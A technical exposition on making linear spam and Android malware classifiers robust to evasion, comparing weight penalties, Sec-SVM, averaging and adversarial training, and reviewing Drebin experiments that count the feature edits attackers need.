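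Low variance makes the problem worse here too. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two classifiers with the same correlation with w*. The first has its remaining weight in directions of high variance, and the second has it in directions of low variance. The second is easier to attack because its remaining weight adds to the norm without adding much to the spread of the scores.

The same paper also extends its simplified model to classifiers with more features than there are hidden variables determining the labels. When robust training was tuned for each case, adding features raised the boundary error slightly but lowered the consistent robust error. The paper's formulas predict that both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large.

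Which classifier counts as more vulnerable can depend on which of the two reference directions is used. If the true weights are (2, 20), a classifier that has learned them exactly allows no consistent attack, but an edit of length 0.20 moves a class mean to the boundary. The classifier with weights (2, 0.2) allows consistent attacks, but from a class mean they require an edit of length 1.03. For a spam filter, Tanay and Griffin's distance is more relevant. A spammer who adds "meeting" changes the statistical evidence that the email is spam, so the attack isn't consistent, but the email still advertises a lottery.

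### Concentration and tilt are different properties

A weight vector can have equal weights on every feature and still be badly tilted. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 independent features. The first has means of +1 and −1 in the two classes and a standard deviation of 0.3. The other 99 have a mean of zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01, so they do not help separate the classes but add little noise. Two classifiers with zero bias compare as follows, with radii measured from a class mean.

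| Weights | E | Angle θ | Error | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the first feature, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 0° | 0.04% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on every feature | 1 | 84° | 0.08% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first classifier has the lowest possible evenness and no tilt, while the second has the highest possible evenness. But a dense attacker needs only a hundredth as much change against the second as against the first. The two are equally safe against a sparse attacker because their largest weights are the same, so a limit on the largest weight would allow both or neither.

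Tanay and Griffin's experiments on images also show that the tilt of a classifier doesn't determine how concentrated its weights are. With a weak penalty, the SVM that separated 3s from 7s was tilted by 83°, and its weights looked like noise spread across the image. After pixel normalisation, the tilt was almost the same, at 86°, but a few pixels dominated. Overfitting concentrates the weights when rare features such as "zymurgy" are the easiest way to fit stray examples, but it can spread them out in images, where many pixels vary a little.

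## Training methods that change the weight distribution

A designer whose classifier relies too heavily on a few features can retrain it with a different penalty on the weights. The penalty that protects best depends on the attacker. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) explains why by proving that an SVM trained with a norm penalty is also the SVM that best withstands a certain amount of worst-case noise in its training data.

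### Penalties as protection against noise

In their model, an opponent edits the m training examples after the designer has chosen w and b. The opponent can divide the edits among the examples in any way, but their sizes must add up to at most c. The designer looks for the lowest total hinge loss after the worst such edits:

min over w, b of max over δ₁, …, δ_m of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)), where ‖δ₁‖_p + … + ‖δ_m‖_p ≤ c.

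If no linear classifier gets every training example right, this problem has the same solutions as

min over w, b of c‖w‖_q + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)),

where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights.

The proof compares the two expressions for fixed w and b. An edit of size s moves a score by at most s‖w‖_q, so it raises the hinge loss by at most that much, and all the edits together add at most c‖w‖_q. The opponent can reach this maximum with a single edit of size c to a misclassified example, whose loss is already positive and so rises by the full amount. Such an example always exists if no classifier labels every example correctly.

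If some classifier gets every training example right, the penalty can exceed the hinge loss that the opponent can add. Suppose every example scores 3 on its correct side, ‖w‖_q is 1 and c is 1. The opponent can lower one score to 2, which adds no hinge loss, but the penalty adds 1. Such a classifier often exists when there are more features than training examples. In that case, the theorem that Faghri and colleagues restate leads to the same choice of norm.

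The standard SVM penalises the square of the ℓ2 norm instead of the norm itself. This changes only how the penalty's strength is expressed, because each value of C corresponds to some value of c.

The result of Xu and colleagues also holds for other bounded sets of edits if they are symmetric, meaning that the attacker can raise any score as far as they can lower it. If each unit of change in feature j counts aⱼ toward the limit on total edits, the matching penalty is the largest |wⱼ|/aⱼ. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who can only add features, because their edits aren't symmetric.

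This model also differs from evasion in that its opponent divides one budget among all examples, including legitimate ones. A spammer can use a full budget on every spam email but can't edit other people's mail. If each of the m examples had its own budget of c, the penalty could grow to as much as mc‖w‖_q. Xu and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for ordinary noise, which is unlikely to be as harmful as possible in every example at once, but spammers may make the most harmful edits they can to all their own messages. The theorem therefore helps in choosing the penalty's norm but not its strength.

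### How each penalty shapes the weights

The matching penalty is ℓ∞ for ℓ1 attacks, ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose malicious and benign inputs are equally frequent, and four features have means of 4, 2, 1 and 1 in the malicious class and −4, −2, −1 and −1 in the benign class. If the penalty is so strong that no score reaches 1, every hinge loss falls linearly with the score, and the average loss is

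1 − (4w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

Training then makes the sum in brackets as large as the penalty allows. Under an ℓ∞ penalty, raising a small weight to the size of the largest one doesn't increase the penalty, so all four weights become equal. Under an ℓ1 penalty, a unit of weight adds the same penalty on every feature, so all the weight goes to the first, where it lowers the loss most. Under an ℓ2 penalty, each further unit added to a weight increases the penalty more than the last, and the weights end up proportional to the means. With zero bias, the robust radii at a class mean are as follows.

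| Penalty | Weights, up to scale | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | (4, 2, 1, 1) | 5.5 | 4.69 | 2.75 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each penalty gives the largest radius against the attack it matches. No linear classifier with zero bias can have a larger radius, because an edit of size 8 in the ℓ1 norm, 4.69 in the ℓ2 norm or 4 in the ℓ∞ norm can move the class mean to the midpoint between the classes.

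The ℓ∞ penalty can increase errors on unattacked inputs when many features are mostly noise. Suppose all features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer adds 100 features with means of ±0.01. A very strong ℓ∞ penalty gives them the same weight as the first four, and the error without an attack rises from 0.003% to 19%. With a weaker penalty, these errors would raise the loss enough for training to reduce the extra weights. The designer therefore has to tune the strength of the penalty.

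### Limits on individual weights

Sec-SVM, which Demontis and colleagues developed to make Drebin harder to evade, limits the weights directly. It solves

min over w, b of ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)), where lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j.

The training algorithm takes small steps that lower the objective. After each step, it projects the weights back into the permitted range by replacing any weight outside its limits with the nearest limit. With limits of ±0.5, for example, the weights (0.9, −0.7, 0.2) become (0.5, −0.5, 0.2). The projection handles each weight separately, so it takes little computation even with a million features.

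Clipping the weights only once, after ordinary training, doesn't let the unclipped weights adjust. In the earlier example of undertraining, an ℓ2 penalty gave a weight of 0.91 to a strong feature and 0.09 to each of the ten weak features that add up to it. Clipping the large weight to 0.5 would shrink every score to 59% of its original value. If a limit of 0.5 applies throughout training, the weights on the weak features can grow to compensate, and all eleven weights become 0.5.

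The scores then stay the same, and a sparse attacker gains at most 0.5 per unit of change instead of 0.91. But the sum of the absolute weights has risen from 1.8 to 5.5, so an ℓ∞ attacker needs only a third as much change.

When every weight has the same limits, ±k, Sec-SVM is a standard SVM with a cap on ‖w‖∞. The ℓ2 penalty still shrinks weights below the cap, so features with little evidence can keep small weights. The designer can also set different limits for each feature, making them wider in proportion to how hard the feature is to change. If the attacker can only add features, only the negative weights need limits, and the positive weights can be as large as accuracy requires.

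### Equal weights on fewer features

An ℓ∞ penalty rarely produces zero weights, which save memory on phones and embedded devices. In their comparison of penalties for SVMs, Demontis and colleagues therefore propose a mixture, the octagonal penalty

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The name comes from the case of two features, where the weights with a penalty of 1 form an octagon. Four of its corners are on the axes, where one weight is zero, and four are on the diagonals, where both weights have the same size. Training with a linear objective tends to end at a corner, so many weights become either zero or equal in size to the largest.

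In the example with four features, a very strong octagonal penalty with ρ = 0.6 gives the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), up to scale. The radii are 6 for ℓ1 attacks, 4.24 for ℓ2 attacks and 3 for ℓ∞ attacks. For ρ below 0.5, only the first feature has any weight, and for ρ above 0.8 all four have equal weights.

The elastic net is an older mixture, which combines the ℓ1 penalty with the squared ℓ2 penalty:

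(1 − λ)‖w‖₁ + (λ/2)‖w‖₂².

It also sets weak features to zero, but it gives the remaining features different weights according to their evidence. It therefore defends better against an ℓ2 attacker than against a sparse attacker.

### Averaging classifiers

Kolcz and Teo's averaging method trains several classifiers on random subsets of the features, without changing the penalty. It then averages their weights, counting the weight of an omitted feature as zero. The result is a single linear classifier that takes no longer to run than any one of them. Sutton and colleagues used a similar method to counter undertraining.

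The example with one strong and ten weak features shows why averaging can make weights more even. Suppose all the classifiers train on the weak features, but only half also train on the strong one. Those with the strong feature learn the same weights as before, while the others give each weak feature a weight of 1. The average weights are 0.45 for the strong feature and 0.55 for each weak one, and E rises from 0.18 to 0.98.

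Biggio, Fumera and Roli compared the method with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the emails rather than of the features. They used emails from the TREC 2007 collection in order of arrival. One set of filters used 20,000 words as features, and the other used SpamAssassin's 549 tests. They trained both sets on 20,000 emails and tested them on the next 20,000.

The table gives results for single classifiers and for averages of 20. The percentage is the share of spam caught without an attack, averaged over thresholds that block between 0 and 10% of legitimate mail. The second number is the cumulative measure of evenness.

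| Features and training method | Single classifier | Each trained on 30% of the features | Each trained on 30% of the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 99.4%, 0.31 | 99.6%, 0.34 | 99.7%, 0.34 |
| Words, SVM | 99.3%, 0.23 | 99.2%, 0.25 | 99.7%, 0.27 |
| SpamAssassin tests, logistic regression | 98.4%, 0.20 | 97.7%, 0.29 | 97.7%, 0.19 |
| SpamAssassin tests, SVM | 98.3%, 0.15 | 96.8%, 0.43 | 98.4%, 0.14 |

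Bagging always made word-based filters more robust against an attacker with perfect knowledge. On the SpamAssassin tests, it made almost no difference, while random feature subsets nearly always helped. When the attacker could make enough edits, some of the averaged filters were at least as robust as SpamAssassin with its hand-set weights.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli suggest that the explanation lies in nine of SpamAssassin's tests, which report the output of a text classifier and separate spam from legitimate mail far better than the rest. Every bagged classifier is trained on all nine and relies on them, but a classifier trained on a random subset of the features may get few or none of the nine and have to use other tests. No small group of words dominates to this extent.

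Averaging brought only modest gains on words, and it mattered much less than the attacker's knowledge of the weights. An attacker who knew the weights reduced the share of spam caught to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per email, both for the single logistic regression and for its averaged versions. An attacker with only a rough idea of the order of the weights needed more than 60 changes, and one who chose words at random needed more than 400.

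### Tests on spam, PDF files and digits

Demontis and colleagues compared five SVMs, with the ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic-net and octagonal penalties, on three tasks.

| | Spam | PDF malware | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails | about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files | images of 8s ("legitimate") and 9s ("malicious") |
| Features | presence of 200 words | counts of 114 keywords | grey levels of 784 pixels |
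| Permitted edits | adding or removing words | adding keywords | changing any pixel |
| Attacks | sparse | sparse | sparse and ℓ2 |

They drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples at random from each data set, trained on half of them and attacked the malicious ones in the other half. The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly. In the PDF attack, no keyword count could exceed the highest count in the training data. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

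To choose the strength and mixture of the penalties, they maximised

AUC + αE + βS

by cross-validation on the training data. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random malicious example scores higher than a random legitimate one. E is the evenness of the weights, and S is the share of weights that are zero. They set β to 0.1, and α to 0.1 for the PDF files and digits and 0.2 for the spam. With α = 0.1, a rise of 0.1 in E makes up for a loss of 0.01 in AUC.

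The ℓ∞ SVM was the most secure on both spam and PDF files. Its detection rate fell more slowly than the others' as more features were changed, which the theory predicts for sparse attacks. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights, so a designer facing sparse attacks can use it to save a good deal of memory with a moderate loss of security.

On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard SVM even though its E was lower. Demontis and colleagues explain that E also counts weights that this attacker can't exploit. The octagonal SVM's many zero weights probably also lowered its E.

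Demontis and colleagues consider the problem negligible because E still helped them balance security against sparsity. But an objective that includes E can favour the wrong classifier, and the designer could replace E with the hardness of evasion.

Training can also count one type of error more heavily than the other. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* finds that both this method and a penalty suited to the attack can make a linear classifier much more secure. If missed malware counts more than a false alarm, training tends to give malware higher scores, so the attacker has more to remove. However, the classifier also blocks more legitimate files.

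### Dense attacks

The evidence on dense attacks is more limited. Demontis and colleagues illustrate them with a single image of a 9, which the attacker tries to disguise as an 8. The sparse attack could change the pixels by 2,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. The dense attack had an ℓ2 budget of 250, or about nine grey levels per pixel if spread evenly over the image. The ℓ∞ and octagonal SVMs resisted the sparse attack better, while the standard and elastic-net SVMs did better against the dense one.

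This ranking agrees with the theory, but one image is weak evidence for it. Demontis and colleagues also compare the altered image's scores across the five classifiers without putting the weights on a common scale. The robust radii would have given a fair comparison.

They also didn't test ℓ∞ attacks, which are the ones the ℓ1 penalty matches. Steunou and colleagues tested these attacks when they compared ordinary and sparse principal component analysis. They used the MNIST digits and small grey images of aeroplanes and frogs, and condensed each image into 100 to 200 weighted sums of pixels. In the sparse version, they kept about 5% of the weights in each sum.

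On the digits, a single-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 reduced the ordinary version's accuracy to below 80%, while the sparse version stayed above 95%. At size 0.2, the sparse version still classified about 70% correctly, while the ordinary version did little better than guessing. Under small ℓ2 attacks, the two versions performed about equally well, but the sparse version lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew. The sparse version's larger advantage under ℓ∞ attacks fits the theory, since sparsity reduces the ℓ1 norm most.

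These results are only indirect evidence for the ℓ1 penalty on a linear classifier. The classifier that took the sums as input was a neural network, and sparse sums don't guarantee sparse weights overall. With about 39 pixels in each sum (5 per cent of 784), 100 sums can together use every pixel. An ℓ1 penalty on the classifier's pixel weights acts directly on the relevant norm.

### Adversarial training

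In adversarial training, the classifier learns from examples that an attacker has already edited as harmfully as possible. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of ε lowers every correct score by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss of logistic regression becomes

Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ε‖w‖₁)).

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study this loss, without a bias term. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty would instead add λ‖w‖₁ to the unedited loss:

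λ‖w‖₁ + Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

Unlike an ordinary L1 penalty, the ‖w‖₁ term inside the adversarial loss fades as the classifier becomes confident, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Let pᵢ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class for example i after the attack. A small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the adversarial loss by ε Σᵢ pᵢ per unit and the ordinary penalty by a constant λ. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the adversarial loss rises by 50 per unit at the start of training, when every pᵢ is 0.5, but by only 1 once the average pᵢ has fallen to 0.01. If the classifier can withstand every permitted change to the training data, the weights keep growing under adversarial training, while an ordinary penalty keeps them finite.

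Adversarial training and an ordinary penalty also differ in which features they drop. Adversarial training gives feature j zero weight if the average of yᵢxᵢⱼ, with each example weighted by pᵢ, is between −ε and ε, because the attacker could then cancel or reverse the feature's average evidence. If this average is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the feature gets no weight, however large the training set. An ordinary penalty's threshold λ applies to a sum over the examples, so if λ is fixed, more data can give the same feature a nonzero weight.

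Globerson and Roweis apply the same idea to deleted features by including the K most harmful deletions in each example's loss. They consider penalties that only spread the weight to be too generic to fit a particular task. The worst deletions depend on which features an email contains, whereas ‖w‖∞ is the same for every email.

### Convergence of adversarial training

Feng and Paudice analyse gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a fixed multiple of the gradient in the direction that lowers the loss. They assume that some classifier gets every training example right after any edit of size ε. For any constant step size, the direction of the weights then converges to the one that maximises

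minᵢ (yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁), with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

This is the smallest ℓ2 distance to the boundary after the ℓ∞ attack. The resulting classifier withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, but another classifier may withstand larger ones. Earlier work had proved convergence to this direction only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features.

Convergence can be very slow. Feng and Paudice give an example with two training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both in the positive class, and ε = 0.25. The attacker can reduce the second feature of the first point to zero, and the best direction gives that feature no weight. After a large number of steps t, the distance from the best direction is about ln ln t / ln t. This expression is 0.19 at a million steps and 0.12 at a trillion.

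In standard logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent with a large step size can make the loss rise and fall at first, but eventually the loss only falls. Feng and Paudice prove that in adversarial training this steady decrease may never begin. They also show that for any sufficiently large number of steps T, there is a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed value, whatever the step size.

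Their data set has one example, with a first feature of 2 and a huge number of tiny features. The attacker can reverse each tiny feature, so its weight should be zero, but each training step moves these weights past zero. Together they can add so much to ‖w‖₁ that they outweigh the progress on the first feature. For T = 100, the construction needs 1.6 billion features, so it shows a worst case and doesn't predict how a typical detector will behave. On any fixed data set that meets their assumption, the loss still approaches zero at a rate of roughly 1/t.

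Alternating between complete attacks and complete retraining can fail in a much smaller example. Suppose two independent features each have a standard deviation of 1, their means are ±2 and ±0.5 depending on the class, and the attacker can change each feature by 1. The best weights without an attack are twice the means of the positive class, so training starts with (4, 1). The designer then repeatedly attacks the latest classifier and trains a new one only on the edited inputs.

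| Weights under attack | Positive-class means after the attack | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| (2, −1) | (1, 1.5) | (2, 3) |
| (2, 3) | (1, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

From then on, the weights alternate between (2, −1) and (2, 3). Each new classifier is the best response to the last attack, but the next attack reverses the second feature again. Under attack, the classifier with weights (2, −1) misclassifies 41% of inputs, and the one with weights (2, 3) misclassifies 44%. Minimising the worst-case loss directly gives the weights (2, 0), which misclassify 16%.

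Designers of linear classifiers can write down the worst-case loss and minimise it with standard software. With the hinge loss and an ℓ∞ attacker, this minimisation is a linear program, as it is for SVMs with an ordinary ℓ1, ℓ∞ or octagonal penalty.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the attacker and on how much memory and accuracy the designer can spare.

| Attacker | Training method | Resulting weights | Accuracy without an attack | Memory and readability |
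|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes few features, all at the same cost | ℓ∞ penalty, or equal limits on all weights | Many of similar size, few zeros | Can fall sharply if many features are mostly noise | Most weights need storing, and many features contribute to each decision |
| The same, but the classifier must be small | Octagonal penalty | Some of equal size, the rest zero | Depends on ρ and on the evidence in the dropped features | Fewer weights to store and explain |
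| Changes few features, at different costs | Separate limits, wider for costly features | Largest where changes cost most | Falls if the most informative features are cheap to change | Most weights need storing |
| Changes few features, and the designer wants to keep the existing training software | Averaging over feature subsets | Usually somewhat more even | Between 0.2 points higher and 1.5 points lower in the spam tests above | No more than for one ordinary classifier, but few zeros |
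| Makes small changes with a limited ℓ2 norm | Standard SVM with a strong ℓ2 penalty | Graded by evidence, few zeros | Falls if the penalty is stronger than accuracy requires | Most weights need storing |
| The same, but the classifier must be small | Elastic net | Graded, with some zeros | Falls if the dropped features matter together | Fewer weights to store and explain |
| Changes every feature by up to ε | ℓ1 penalty, or adversarial training with ε‖w‖₁ in the loss | Concentrated, often many zeros | Falls if many weak features matter together | Often the least memory and the shortest explanations |

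## Counting the edits needed: tests on an Android malware detector

A designer can test whether retraining has made a detector harder to evade by attacking it and counting the changes needed. Demontis and colleagues did this in 2017 with Sec-SVM, their linear SVM with limits on its weights, using the features of the Android malware detector Drebin. An attacker with full knowledge of an ordinary SVM reduced its detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app, while the same reduction against Sec-SVM took fifteen changes.

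### The security evaluation curve

The designer first scores benign apps that the classifier hasn't seen in training, and sets the threshold so that the classifier flags a fixed share of them, such as 1%. This share is the false-positive rate. The designer then attacks every malicious app in the test set with a budget of one changed feature, then two, then three, and records the share that still scores above the threshold each time. Plotting this detection rate against the budget gives the security evaluation curve. The false-positive rate stays the same throughout because the designer changes neither the threshold nor the benign apps.

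The hardness of evasion, which is the average number of edits needed, equals the sum of the curve's heights. An app that needs k edits to evade detection is still detected at budgets of 0 to k − 1, so it adds to the curve at k points. For the three spam emails that needed 1, 1 and 10 edits, the curve starts at 100%, stays at 33% from one edit to nine, and drops to zero at ten. The heights add up to 1 + 9 · ⅓ = 4, the average number of edits. Unlike the average, the curve also shows that one edit is enough for two of the three emails.

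For a linear classifier with binary features, the greedy rule finds the best attack at every budget, so the curve shows the worst case. With other classifiers, an attack can fail for technical reasons and make the classifier look safer than it is. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) looks for such failures and found none when it repeated the Drebin test on a linear SVM. The SVM's accuracy under attack was 58% when the attacker could add five features and 0% when the limit was 25.

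*Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, runs this kind of test on a linear SVM with more than 1.2 million features. The SVM detects 95.04% of unmodified malware at a false-positive rate of 2%. The attacker then edits ten malicious apps, and the limit on additions to each app rises in steps of four, up to 28. Fewer than ten additions are enough to disguise half of the apps. Each app accounts for ten percentage points of the detection rate, however, so a serious test needs many more apps.

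The range of budgets matters too. In 2025, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a competition for Android malware detectors that included Drebin's SVM and Sec-SVM. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) explain in *DeepTrust* that a detector could flag at most 1% of benign apps. In the part that involved editing feature vectors, the organisers measured detection at 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes, and ranked the entries by the result at 100. These budgets are useful for comparing strong detectors, but they don't show whether a detector fails after two changes or twenty.

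In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), adding 12 well-chosen features to each malicious program reduced another detector's detection rate to 9.9%, while adding features at random didn't reduce it. The drop therefore depended on which features were added, not just on the programs being changed.

### Why detection of unmodified malware is not enough

The detection rate on unmodified malware is only the starting point of the curve. Two detectors can have the same results on unmodified apps but take different numbers of changes to evade. Suppose each catches 95% of unmodified malware, and every app they catch scores 1.8 above the threshold. If the attacker can exploit several weights of 2.5 in one detector, he can evade it with one change. If the largest weights he can exploit in the other are 0.5, he needs four changes.

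Overall accuracy is even less informative, because malware is rare. The Drebin collection has 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, so a detector that labels every app benign is right 95.6% of the time.

A designer who tunes a classifier only for detection of unmodified malware may therefore pick fragile settings. Demontis and colleagues instead chose the settings that maximised

A + λS, where S = (A₁ + … + A_M) / M.

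Here A is the detection rate without an attack, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and A_m is the rate when the attacker can change up to m features. S is the average height of the curve from 1 to M changes. The detection rates were estimated by cross-validation, with an attacker who knows the weights and can add and remove features. Unlike evenness, S counts only the weights that the attacker can exploit.

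Demontis and colleagues set λ to 0.01. Suppose one setting detects 95% of unmodified malware and averages 40% under attack, while another detects 94.5% and averages 70%. Adding λ times the second figure to the first gives 0.954 and 0.952, so the less secure setting scores higher. With λ = 0.1, the totals would be 0.99 and 1.015, and the more secure setting would score higher. Since S can't exceed 1, a λ of 0.01 means that no gain in security can make up for losing more than one percentage point of detection. They wanted to avoid harming the detection of unmodified apps unnecessarily, and this choice is partly why Sec-SVM loses little accuracy there.

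The designer also has to choose M. Suppose one detector catches 90% of malware with up to ten changed features and none beyond that, while another catches 60% with any number of changed features up to twenty. With M = 20, the averages are 45% and 60%, which favours the second detector. But if real attackers can change only five features, the first is better.

### The Drebin experiment

The apps in the Drebin collection date from 2010 to 2012. Their labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on a file. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did.

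In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random. They trained the classifiers on half of these and set aside the other half for attackers who train a substitute classifier. The remaining apps, about 67,000, formed the test set. They kept only the 10,000 features, out of more than a million, whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps, and this reduction hardly affected accuracy. Of these, 3,010 come from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and 6,990 from the app's code.

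They compared three main classifiers, all with C = 1. The largest absolute weights are averages over the ten runs.

| Classifier | Training | Largest absolute weight |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, as in Drebin | standard ℓ2 penalty | about 2.5 |
| Averaged SVMs | 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the training apps and half of the features | about 1 |
| Sec-SVM | ℓ2 penalty and limits on every weight | 0.5 |

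All targeted attacks edited the feature vectors. One attacker could only add features, by changing a 0 to a 1. A stronger attacker could also remove code features, by changing a 1 to a 0, but neither could remove manifest features. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) also tests only feature vectors, partly because this gives more control over the experiment. Such a test measures how the classifier responds to a set of changes, but not whether an attacker could build a working app with those features.

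### Results with full knowledge

At a false-positive rate of 1%, two changes reduced the SVM's detection rate to 60%, while it took fifteen changes to reduce Sec-SVM's to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, but the ratio of the two counts is 7.5.

Any such ratio depends on the detection rate at which the curves are compared, so it need not be the same at 30%. A later attack, *DroidBreaker* (2026), evaded Drebin's SVM with an average of 1.0 changes and Sec-SVM with 6.2, a ratio of 6.2.

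The largest weights of the SVM and Sec-SVM differ by a factor of only five. Two changes to an app can shift the SVM's score by at most 5 points, and fifteen changes can shift Sec-SVM's score by at most 7.5 points. The number of changes needed also depends on the apps' scores and on which weights the attacker can use.

The SVM fell to 60% after two changes in this test, while in SecML's example the attacker needed several more to disguise half of the apps. In that example, the attacker could only add features, the false-positive rate was 2% instead of 1%, and the penalty on the weights was ten times as strong, each of which tends to make evasion harder. A count of edits is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the permitted changes and the training settings.

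### Which features the attacker changes

Demontis and colleagues also calculated how often the attacker with full knowledge, who can add and remove features, would change each feature of a malicious app. The attacker changes a feature often if its weight is large and many malicious apps allow the change. The table lists some of the features changed most often.

| Feature | Share of malware that has it | Changed in SVM attack | Changed in attack on averaged SVMs | Changed in Sec-SVM attack | Type of change |
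|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call that reads the text of a message | 2.40% | 89.60% | 3.99% | under 0.03% | added |
| Permission to use account credentials | 0.05% | 65.77% | 67.57% | under 0.03% | added |
| Touchscreen listed as hardware | 0.60% | 64.01% | 41.75% | under 0.03% | added |
| Call that identifies the network operator | 46.41% | 36.08% | 43.12% | 39.88% | removed |
| Call for extra network information | 24.81% | 19.25% | 13.42% | 10.25% | removed |
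| Call that requests a system service | 93.44% | under 3.53% | under 0.12% | 11.02% | removed |

Against the SVM, the attacker's five most frequent changes all added features with large negative weights, whose presence counts as evidence that an app is benign. Each of these features occurs in at most 3.5% of malware, so the attacker can add the same few to almost every malicious app. Oddly, one of them is the call that reads text messages, which sounds more like something malware would do. Perhaps other features that occur with it already have large positive weights, but the experiment doesn't test this.

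The attacker's five most frequent edits against Sec-SVM all removed features, and these features occur in 9% to 93% of malware. Almost all of Sec-SVM's weights are close to its upper or lower limit, so no feature's weight stands out among those with the same sign. How often he changes a feature therefore depends on how many malicious apps have it and whether he can remove it.

The attacker prefers removing features because the classifier's positive weights have a wider limit than its negative ones. Demontis and colleagues tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, and chose among them by cross-validation. Since the largest weight was 0.5, the chosen limits were probably +0.5 and −0.1. Removing a feature could then lower the score by up to 0.5, but adding one could lower it by at most 0.1. This helps the defender, since adding features is usually easier than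 removing them.

Sec-SVM's weights are still not perfectly even. If all 10,000 features had equal absolute weights, each would have 0.01% of the total. The call that identifies the network operator has 0.04% in Sec-SVM, while the call that reads text messages has 0.25% in the SVM. In the averaged SVMs, the largest share among the listed features is 0.19%, so averaging evened out the weights much less than Sec-SVM's limits did.

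### Attackers who know less

Demontis and colleagues compared the fully informed attacker with three who know less.

| Attacker | What he knows | How he chooses the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | nothing about the detector | applies a general tool for obscuring code |
| Imitator | the features, and a sample of malicious and benign apps | makes malware resemble the benign sample |
| Substitute trainer | the same, and the training method | trains his own classifier and attacks its weights |
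| Fully informed | the trained weights as well | attacks the real weights |

The untargeted attacker did little damage. The researchers used about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections, which a commercial tool had obscured in seven ways. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate never fell below 90% for any classifier, and the ordinary SVM looked almost as safe as Sec-SVM in this test. The tool changes many code features but leaves most of the manifest alone, and it doesn't target the features with the largest weights.

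The attacker who trains a substitute classifier uses the 30,000 apps the researchers had set aside. His weights won't match the real ones exactly, so he will waste some changes on features that matter less than he thinks. Sec-SVM's detection rate again fell more slowly than the other classifiers' rates. This attacker's apps come from the same collection as the training data, which makes the test fairly easy for him. With older apps, or apps from another source, he would probably learn a less accurate substitute.

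Demontis and colleagues concede that Sec-SVM may still perform unsatisfactorily against both an attacker who trains a substitute detector and a fully informed one. They suggest retraining the detector often and varying how its training data is collected, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. This could help against a substitute trained on old data, but it helps less if the attacker can send test apps to the current detector, as Lowd and Meek's spammers did with spam filters.

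### Imitating benign apps

The imitator doesn't train a classifier. He estimates the weight of each feature as

ŵⱼ = P(xⱼ = 1 | malicious) − P(xⱼ = 1 | benign),

the difference between the shares of malicious and benign apps that have it. If 10% of malicious apps and 40% of benign ones have a feature, its estimated weight is −0.3, and he adds it early. He then follows the greedy rule with these estimates in place of the real weights.

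When only a few edits are allowed, imitation does less damage than the better-informed attacks. For example, only 0.05% of malware has the permission to use account credentials. If 2% of benign apps had it, the imitator would estimate its weight at about −0.02 and add it late. The fully informed attacker adds it early because he can see its large weight in the SVM. The imitator also estimates each feature's weight separately, whereas training sets the weights jointly.

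With enough changes, however, imitation works against any weights. A classifier's output depends only on the feature vector, so if the edited malicious apps have the same distribution of feature vectors as benign apps, the classifier must flag the same share of both. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detects 1% of the malware. Lowering the threshold until it detects half of the malware would also make it flag half of the benign apps. Neither retraining nor switching to a non-linear classifier can solve this as long as the features stay the same.

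In the experiment, the imitator came close to this point after many changes, even though he couldn't remove any manifest features. Demontis and colleagues show this by comparing the average number of features the apps have in each of Drebin's eight feature groups. This is only indirect evidence, since malicious and benign apps could match on all eight averages and still differ in which features occur together. The fully informed attacker's malware resembled benign apps less closely, because he needed to get past only one set of weights.

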